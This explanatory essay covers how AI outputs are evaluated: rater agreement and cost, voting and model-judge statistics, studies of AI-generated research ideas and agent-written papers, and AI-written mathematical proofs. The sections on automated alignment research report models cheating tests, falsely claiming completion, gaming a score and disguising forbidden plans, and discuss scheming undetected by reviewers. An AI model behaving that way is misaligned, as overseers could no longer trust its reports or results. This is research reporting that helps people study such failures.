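Non-specialists who rated early language models did about as well. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors ranked outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Early RLHF projects reported agreement rates of 63% to 77%. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI chose its contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers, so the rates partly reflect that selection.

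Experts agree no more often than these contractors, because the experts' tasks are harder. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed on about 65% of the most difficult pairs of summaries and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. But discussion takes several people's time for every item, and colleagues can talk each other into the same mistake. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, since two raters who always make the same errors agree perfectly.

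### What experts charge

Companies now specialise in hiring professionals to train and test AI systems. Mercor, one of the best known, advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, according to Fortune (2026). The company claimed to pay experts an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total. On its own site, Mercor has offered emergency physicians $100 to $200.

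At $86 an hour, a 109-minute review costs $156, almost twice GDPval's estimate. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts contractors' pay at 60% to 70% of Mercor's revenue, so the client would pay between $220 and $260 for one review. These figures come from a company with a commercial interest and from research for its investors, so they indicate only the general level of prices.

### Twenty-seven votes against one expert

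When an expert's judgement costs this much, a developer might prefer to combine many cheap ones. As an invented example, suppose that an expert picks the better of two answers 85% of the time and a cheap rater does so 60% of the time. If the cheap raters make errors independently, a majority vote of 27 is right 86% of the time, slightly more often than the expert. At $86 per expert review, the 27 votes cost less in total if each costs less than about $3.20, which pays for almost 13 minutes of work at $15 an hour.

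But 60% may be an average. Raters might be right 75% of the time on two thirds of the items and only 30% of the time on the remaining third, where something misleads them.

| Cheap raters voting | Majority right if accuracy is 60% on every item | Majority right if accuracy is 75% on two thirds and 30% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 63% |
| 9 | 73% | 67% |
| 27 | 86% | 67% |
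| 101 | 98% | 67% |

In the second case, voting removes almost all errors on the easier items but adds errors on the misleading ones. A single rater gets 30% of the misleading items right, and a majority vote of 27 raters gets 1.4% right. Voting cancels out random errors but amplifies errors that most raters share. A developer can't tell from the raters' average accuracy which case applies.

In real projects, a majority vote improves on a single labeller, but by less than it would if labellers' errors were independent. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, individual labellers agreed with researchers 72% of the time on items that several of them had judged, and the majority of three agreed 77% of the time. Independent errors would have raised the majority's agreement to 81%. Shared errors may explain the difference, although the researchers' own inconsistency also limits how often anyone can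 agree with them.

### What a fixed budget buys

A developer who can pay for 1,000 ratings can collect one on each of 1,000 items or ten on each of 100. With N items and K ratings per item, the uncertainty of a model's average score, measured as a variance, is:

variation between items / N + variation between ratings of the same item / (N × K)

When the budget fixes the total number of ratings, collecting one rating per item gives the most precise average. The error from noise in individual ratings depends only on that total, but the error from sampling a limited set of items shrinks as more items are rated. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) confirms this in practice, since single ratings consistently gave more stable rankings than double ratings on half as many documents.

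*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) recommends the opposite. It found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison between two models more reproducible on the same budget. The right number probably depends on what the test is for. One rating per item is enough to estimate an average, but testing whether a model reproduces people's range of reactions requires many.

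Both calculations can be too optimistic, because a harsh rater who judges 500 items doesn't give 500 independent opinions. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took each rater's habits into account, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxic-language dataset.

Evaluators face a similar choice when items are long. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes a test of systems that answer questions and cite sources. Each sentence of an answer could cite up to 20 passages, and judges had to read a passage of 500 to 1,000 characters to check each citation. The organisers didn't have the resources to check them all, so they chose to cover more topics by checking only the first passage cited for each sentence. This meant that a bad second citation didn't lower a system's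 score in this assessment.

A budget also covers fewer judgements if raters have to explain them, but the explanations can show a developer what to fix. GDPval's experts wrote that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed instructions. OpenAI then wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work, especially the layout, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The improvement also shows that appearance influences specialists.

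### Raters who ask a chatbot

The cheapest human raters may not be doing the work themselves. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts, at $1 per summary for about four minutes' work. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from those people had written before ChatGPT existed, and recorded which workers pasted text.

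The classifier attributed between 33% and 46% of the 46 new summaries to a language model, depending on its confidence threshold. It flagged none of the five that workers had typed without pasting anything. The sample was small. Summarising is also unusually easy to hand over to a chatbot, so raters who only click on the better answer may behave differently.

The main danger in relying on voting is that the raters stop being independent. In the example with 27 raters, suppose that nine of them ask the same chatbot, which is also right 60% of the time. Their nine votes are then always the same, and the majority is right only 64% of the time instead of 86%. That is only slightly better than the 60% the developer could have got by asking the chatbot directly.

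### Sending only some items to people

Another way to save money is to have people judge only some of the items, as Jain and colleagues did with factual sentences. Miranda and colleagues (2024) developed this idea for the comparisons used in RLHF.

For professional work, it may be hard to tell in advance which items need a person. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases physicians would dispute, using features such as response length. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their best predictor picked the disputed one 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A similar attempt for images of diabetic eye disease, which doctors grade in a more standardised way, reached 78%. A second opinion matters most for disputed cases, though these aren't necessarily the ones a model judge gets wrong.

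Selection also distorts the score if a judge skips the items it is unsure about and the model under test does unusually well or badly on them. Even good selection helps little if the judge is biased. In one experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), choosing the most informative comparisons raised the share of top candidates found only from 50% to 51%. Correcting the judge's bias alone raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%.

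### What a model judge can save

Model judges cost far less than experts. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements by GPT-4, or 4 cents each, so the price of one GDPval review would have covered more than 2,000 of them. Developers now use model judges to compare models, supply training rewards and filter training data, as *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most of these systems either treat the judge's verdict as the truth or correct it by rules of thumb.

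The share of answers that a judge passes is a misleading score even if the judge is fairly accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation:

share passed = share right × pass rate for right answers + share wrong × false positive rate

Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time scores 55%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 83%. The weaker model's score is too high, the stronger model's is too low, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 28. A developer who knows the judge's two error rates can calculate each model's true accuracy from its score, but estimating those rates requires answers with human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the number of labels needed for this correction to help rises more than tenfold as the judge's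 accuracy falls from 90% to 60%.

The error rates can also differ from one model to the next, so each new model needs fresh labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many expert labels a judge can then save. The method they analysed adds two averages:

estimate = judge's average score on many answers + average of (expert's score − judge's score) on a few answers

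The first average is precise but biased. The second removes the bias but adds some noise, because it rests on few expert labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the expert's, the judge can save at most a share ρ² of the expert labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method does better with the same randomly chosen answers and right-or-wrong scores. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half the expert labels no matter how many answers it scores, whenever it agrees with the experts no more often than the model gives right answers.

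High agreement with experts is weak evidence that a judge is useful. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. At best, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so half its flags are false and ρ² is 0.44. A judge that passes every answer also grades 900 correctly, but it saves no labels.

Without correction, even accurate judges can get rankings badly wrong. GPT-4 answered 84% of the MMLU exam questions correctly. Dorner and colleagues used its answers as the key to grade Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of Claude Sonnet with some errors corrected. The better versions scored worse, because a model gains a point for sharing one of the judge's mistakes and loses it when that mistake is corrected. If nothing more is known about a judge's errors, the judge would have to agree with experts on more than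 99% of answers to guarantee the right order for models only a few points apart.

In the experiments with corrected scores, the saving in labels was often much smaller than one half, especially on MMLU. When judges gave right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving exceeded one half only when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge state probabilities helped somewhat. Using Llama-3.1-405B as the judge then saved slightly more than half the labels for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but less than half for the stronger Claude 3.5.

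The same limit applies to crowd workers who are less accurate than the model they rate, but not to tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could, in theory, make each expert label as useful as up to 20 labels.

GDPval's automatic grader is far from that. Its comparisons don't meet the condition for the one-half limit, because the best models win only about half of them, but the formula with ρ² still gives a rough answer. If we ignore ties and assume that the experts and the grader each prefer the model's work half the time, 65.7% agreement means a correlation of 2 × 0.657 − 1, or 0.31. ρ² is then about 0.1, so the grader would save about one expert review in ten.

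## Research ideas judged before and after they were carried out

GDPval's graders compared finished work, but experts who read a research proposal have less evidence to judge by, because nobody has run the experiments yet. Funders and supervisors often judge proposals, and developers want to know whether a language model can write good ones. A team at Stanford asked researchers to score written ideas, then paid others to carry them out.

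### Scores for proposals

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each. The proposals were for new ways of prompting language models, in areas such as maths, coding or social bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated a proposal on the same topic as each human one.

The model wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and picked the best through a tournament of paired comparisons. The team chose this model to rank the ideas because it did best at telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones, getting 71.4% of pairs right. For a third group of proposals, the lead author picked the best of the model's ideas himself.

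All the proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in a uniform style. In a small test, experts then correctly identified whether an idea came from a human or a machine half the time, no better than guessing. Seventy-nine reviewers scored the proposals without knowing who had written them, and spent an average of 32 minutes on each review.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | Model's ideas, chosen by the model | Model's ideas, chosen by a person |
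|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the team treated reviews, ideas or reviewers as the data points. Its other leads were smaller or depended on that choice.

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The model's proposals were also longer, at 1,186 words compared with 902, which may have helped them.

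Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement scores (0.85) and barely with their feasibility scores (0.10). Reviewers also often disagreed with each other. When the team used half of each idea's reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with 56.1% of those placements, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was 71.9% for papers at the ICLR conference, where reviewers can see results.

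### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's. Each researcher received a random idea on a topic they had chosen, without learning its source. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. They could change experimental details, such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know the source either, scored the papers and code.

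| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the ideas were carried out, the model's ideas dropped significantly more than the human ones on all four scores. The ranking also reversed, putting the human ideas ahead, but the evidence for this is much weaker. With each idea as one data point, the human lead isn't significant on any score. If each review is counted separately, the lead is significant on every score in the table except novelty, but several reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence about how human and machine ideas compare.

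Luck may explain part of the drop. The model's ideas that researchers carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while all its proposals in the first experiment averaged about 5.5. The human ideas they carried out had scored slightly below the human average. Unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average on a second measurement. This could account for up to about 0.75 points of the 1.83-point difference between the two groups' changes in effectiveness scores, leaving more than a point unexplained.

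The fall in novelty scores is odd, since running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. Perhaps the first reviewers gave ideas credit for sounding new, and later reviewers could more easily see the resemblance to earlier methods because they read a description of the idea as carried out.

The reviewers' written comments help explain why scores changed. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the value of an idea was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out", but still had to score it. Reviewers of the finished projects almost always discussed the results. They found, for instance, that a method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than prompting the model to show empathy. They also complained about missing comparisons and high computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.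 The proposal reviewers couldn't see the results, but they also missed problems they could have found in the experiment plans.

Six of the model's ideas included human evaluation, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. One of these ideas was praised for its plan to recruit native speakers of several languages, then criticized after it was carried out for having no human evaluation. Leaving out all six didn't change the conclusions.

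On most measures, an idea's score before the experiments was only weakly related to its score afterwards. Among the model's ideas, the proposals that reviewers found most exciting tended to produce less exciting projects.

Si and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is modest and that prompting research may not represent other fields. The model dates from 2024. Researchers also spent more time carrying out the human ideas (113 hours against 94), though reviewers found both sets of projects about equally faithful to the original proposals and gave their code the same average score. The later scores still measure reviewers' approval. Like the first group, the second group of reviewers judged by reading, for about 52 minutes per project, but they had results to read.

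### Two papers and the people who knew the question

AI agents can now both propose research projects and carry them out. Some developers have tested this by submitting machine-written papers to conferences for blind review. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that an acceptance is weak evidence. When NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted. If each bad paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

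Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its internal weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model for tabular data loses accuracy because the incoming data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and separate funds for computing.

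The agents did all the engineering, except that the team had to fix one bug in the agent software. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

A quick reader might have noticed the amount of work, the cautious claims and the code for reproducing every result. One of the automatic review tools that the agents consulted recommended accepting early drafts. The authors looked at whether the experiments supported the conclusions:

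- **The alarm:** the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none useful, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, called the step a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent's alternative beat two established methods, but only on data that the agent or others had altered artificially. On real changes its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 means guessing, and the paper didn't compare it with the rivals there. Nguyen also recognised much of the contribution from earlier work.
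- **The personality traits:** David Africa found that the main traits looked hand-picked, that one measure might be circular, and that the choices seemed to have been made after the results were known.

Some of this took expert knowledge to notice, but much of it was visible in the papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDF pointed out that failure with six hand-designed statistics doesn't rule out success with others. But it listed such objections among many minor ones and mostly returned a "weak reject". The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

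The agents didn't seem to be exaggerating their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims that their data contradicted. But the agents lacked judgement about which experiments would settle the question.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and one member co-wrote one of the original papers. The team discloses all this. When the team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, most of the same failures appeared, though the new agent did find a dataset with real changes.

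### When safety depends on judging research

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider what happens if poor judgement of research affects decisions about safety. They examine a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as intended. Each generation of agents would gather evidence about the next. People or agents would then combine this evidence to estimate the probability that the next generation isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own).

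The argument assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming either. It goes as follows:

1. Alignment research includes tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding how much a test of a weak, safe model reveals about a stronger one.
2. Agents trained on such judgements will make errors that human reviewers tend to miss.
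3. Most sciences correct such errors through later experiments, but here the correction might come only after developers have released a dangerous system.
4. A safety estimate could therefore be confident and badly wrong without anyone having tried to deceive.

Human researchers make undetected errors too. For example, physicists long accepted the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light. Bowkis and colleagues claim that errors in machine research will be harder to catch, but some of their reasons are much better supported than others.

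#### Selection for approval

The best-supported reason is that training on human feedback removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters missed more errors after the model was trained, and the sneaky prover in Kirchner and colleagues' game learned to make errors that people found harder to spot. Neither experiment involved research. The Stanford results fit this explanation, since the model's ideas were selected by a ranker chosen for predicting reviewers' decisions and lost their lead once they were carried out. But nobody scored unranked ideas for comparison, so the ranking may not have caused the loss.

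Bowkis and colleagues go further and suggest that machine research could contain more errors after human review than equivalent human research. Selection alone doesn't imply this, because the outcome depends on how hard developers optimise for approval and how often agents can earn approval by being right. In the invented example near the start, 17% of the answers that raters approved before training were wrong. Light training (β = 0.1) lowered this to 15%, even though almost all the remaining errors were persuasive ones, while stronger training (β = 0.02) raised it to 56%.

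Bowkis and colleagues also cite high rates of misconduct on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misbehave under pressure, but the researchers who measured the misconduct evidently caught it, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are currently easy to detect.

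#### Unfamiliar mistakes and arguments

Machine errors might not resemble human ones, so reviewers might not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. The clearest evidence from the two rejected papers goes against this concern. Overgeneralising from a few failures and hand-picking examples are familiar human mistakes, and when Africa found the experiments "bizarre", their strangeness made him more critical.

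Some future arguments may be impossible for human reviewers to judge, for instance because they use concepts that people don't have. This is a prediction about systems much more capable than today's, and Bowkis and colleagues offer no data for it either. However, mathematicians already face proofs too long to read in full.

Studies of reviewers can't easily settle either point, because errors that nobody notices don't appear in reviews. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them.

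#### Errors that occur together

Agents that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes, so ten papers may provide much less evidence than they appear to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to be scheming or safe. A safe model passes every test, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming from 50% to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rely on a false assumption and that any model would pass them. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then:

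(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10) / (1 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10) ≈ 9%

More tests based on the same assumption can't bring it below about 9%. Even if each of the ten papers were accurate about its own test, the combined estimate would still be wrong by a factor of almost 100.

Some evidence suggests that machine research lacks variety. In Si and colleagues' experiment, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic were distinct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for ways to reduce sycophancy, and 98% of the methods they proposed trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Those agents read the same literature survey and could see one another's results, which probably encouraged them to converge. Similar methods also don't necessarily share mistakes, and neither experiment measured whether errors were more correlated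 than among human researchers.

#### Possible remedies

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for these tasks. Developers could train them on something easier to check, such as predicting the outcomes of experiments, and hope the skill carries over. But confirming that it has requires judging the difficult task. Developers could also use scalable oversight to split a hard judgement into easier parts. Some parts would still require judgement, and methods such as debate have no satisfactory way to recombine probabilities that depend on one another.

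### Research with a score

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study did well on a different kind of alignment research. They worked on ten known failures that researchers already have tests for, including sycophancy, deception and invented facts. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score.

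For each test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. The geometric mean multiplies the shares together and takes a root, so a method that made no progress on one of the tests scored zero overall. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

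For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for wider testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For almost every failure, these methods also reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

The team also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers, like the people who wrote the Stanford proposals, had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts. Because the scores are noisy, the highest one also overstates how good that method is. The comparison therefore reflects the value of feedback as much as the quality of the ideas, and Chen and colleagues don't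 treat it as a direct contest.

Claude Opus 4.8 was also the model that failed on the two unpublished questions, so a difference in ability can't explain the contrast. The tasks differed in several ways, but having a score probably mattered most. An agent with a score can discover within about an hour that a plausible idea doesn't work, and drop it. It doesn't need to know in advance which ideas are good or persuade a reviewer. The score depends on whether a method reduces sycophancy, regardless of how correct or impressive its explanation is.

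A numerical score isn't enough on its own, though. The agent that worked on the alarm could measure its detectors' performance, but it also chose the data, most of which was artificial. People chose the tests for Chen and colleagues' agents and hid one of them from the agents. Even then, improvements from optimising against a single test didn't carry over to others.

A monitor found agents trying to game the score in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents reran the same method hoping for a luckier result, and some copied the format of a test into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. No cheating attempt became a reported method. However, the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it could miss whatever that model tends to overlook in its own work. Language models also graded some of the tests.

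Chen and colleagues agree with Bowkis and colleagues about the limits of their result. They say it may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that their tests only approximate how a model behaves in real use. They add that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. Someone still has to judge whether a set of tests covers the failures that matter, and people can't tell from the scores when that judgement is wrong.

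## Mathematical proofs that people cannot read in full

Experts who grade machine-written proofs agree much more often about the result than about the reasoning. In *IMProofBench* (2025), mathematicians graded language models' solutions to research-level problems. The graders agreed in 93.7% of comparisons on whether the end result was correct, but in only 66.7% on whether the logic was faulty. They disagreed this often even though a proof either establishes its conclusion or doesn't, which should make it easier to judge than a research proposal.

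These rates give a rough idea of how accurate the graders are. Suppose that two graders answer the same yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability a, and that their mistakes are independent. Then:

agreement rate = a² + (1 − a)²

On these assumptions, a grader judges the end result correctly about 97% of the time and the logic about 79% of the time. If graders share some mistakes, their true accuracy is lower. Some of the disagreement may also come from graders who are stricter about small gaps in an argument, which isn't quite the same as being wrong.

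*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collected human verdicts on more than 5,000 machine-written proofs, including solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It compared models' final answers with their full proofs, because a model can reach the right answer through an invalid argument. It also tested automatic graders against the human verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the existing models, and a model with only 8 billion parameters did about as well after training on the verdicts, though both still made errors.

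### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. An unreleased OpenAI model wrote most of the text. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results that the company considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The company consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel did not endorse the results.

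OpenAI gave figures for how many problems the model had attempted, but didn't publish its prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

How far to trust the model's apparent solutions depends partly on how many problems it failed to solve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model solved 400 of the 4,000 problems, and that for 5% of the other 3,600 it wrote a wrong proof that looked right. Then 180 of its 580 apparent solutions, or 31%, would be wrong. At the same 5% rate, this share would be larger on harder problems, because the model would solve fewer of them.

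A computer can remove such failures by checking the proof if someone writes it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. According to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had released about 50% of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures may measure different things.

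A Lean proof may also cover only part of what a group of manuscripts claims. One group concerned Calderón's problem, the question of whether electrical measurements on an object's surface determine how well each part of its interior conducts. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) points out that OpenAI's published Lean proof covered a case in which the measurements don't determine the conductivity, but not the theorem that they do for smooth materials.

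#### The sign error

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying assumptions and updating a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Reports differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg reported that OpenAI attributed the discoveries to an internal audit, while a later Infobae article, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Nobody had caught that error before the announcement. Alex Townsend of Cornell University was not surprised that one error had spread through several manuscripts. He thought OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first.

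Other mathematicians had trouble even deciding what to read. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found the list of abstracts overwhelming at about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

The writing varied widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the ones he read were better at citing other people's work. A senior colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, tried to read a manuscript on one of his favourite problems but couldn't follow it, and would have rejected it at once if he had been refereeing it for a journal.

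24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results. Its response described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This doesn't establish that the result is wrong, since a model judge may rate a claim as doubtful simply because it would be surprising if true.

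Bad writing makes errors harder to find, but it is not evidence of bad mathematics. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without a Lean proof. Michael Douglas of Harvard University was more enthusiastic and called the release the start of a new era.

#### Corrections and confirmations by December

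The three withdrawals and 14 revisions affect 2.4% of the manuscripts. That figure is a poor estimate of the error rate, because OpenAI announced the changes within days, when few people could have read much. Nobody appears to have published a full count of the results that outsiders have confirmed.

*Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* lists Lean proofs by outsiders that confirm several of the October results. Joris Roos formalised an estimate for the trilinear Hilbert transform, Juan Manfredi formalised a theorem about infinity-harmonic functions, and Alex Kontorovich wrote a direct Lean proof of a result about the Riemann zeta function. Others have already extended OpenAI's results. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), for example, includes Lean code for its new theorems.

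### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Well before AI began writing proofs, some were too long for human reviewers to verify with certainty. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were "99% certain" that it was correct. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts.

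On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from its average pattern. It is about the zeta function, which for suitable values of s equals:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to almost all complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every s at which ζ(s) = 0, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of 1/2.

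Alpöge published a four-page note and a proof in Lean, but no conventional paper. He wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). When the proof appeared, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* said that checking it could take weeks.

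It took a day. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, issued a joint statement. They expressed "full confidence" in the proof and certified that the theorem's statement and its proof were both correct, as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland checked the files separately at MIT and put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero". Fields Medal winner James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was "98 or 99 percent certain", according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

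A 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, became public on the same day and claimed to prove the same hypothesis. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reports that the manuscript has no comparable check and that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). In early December the institute had not decided how to treat a proof that depended so heavily on AI. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted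 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026).

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that by 1 December nobody had documented a fundamental error in the argument, but no independent reviewer had gone through all of it.

### How the kernel checks a proof

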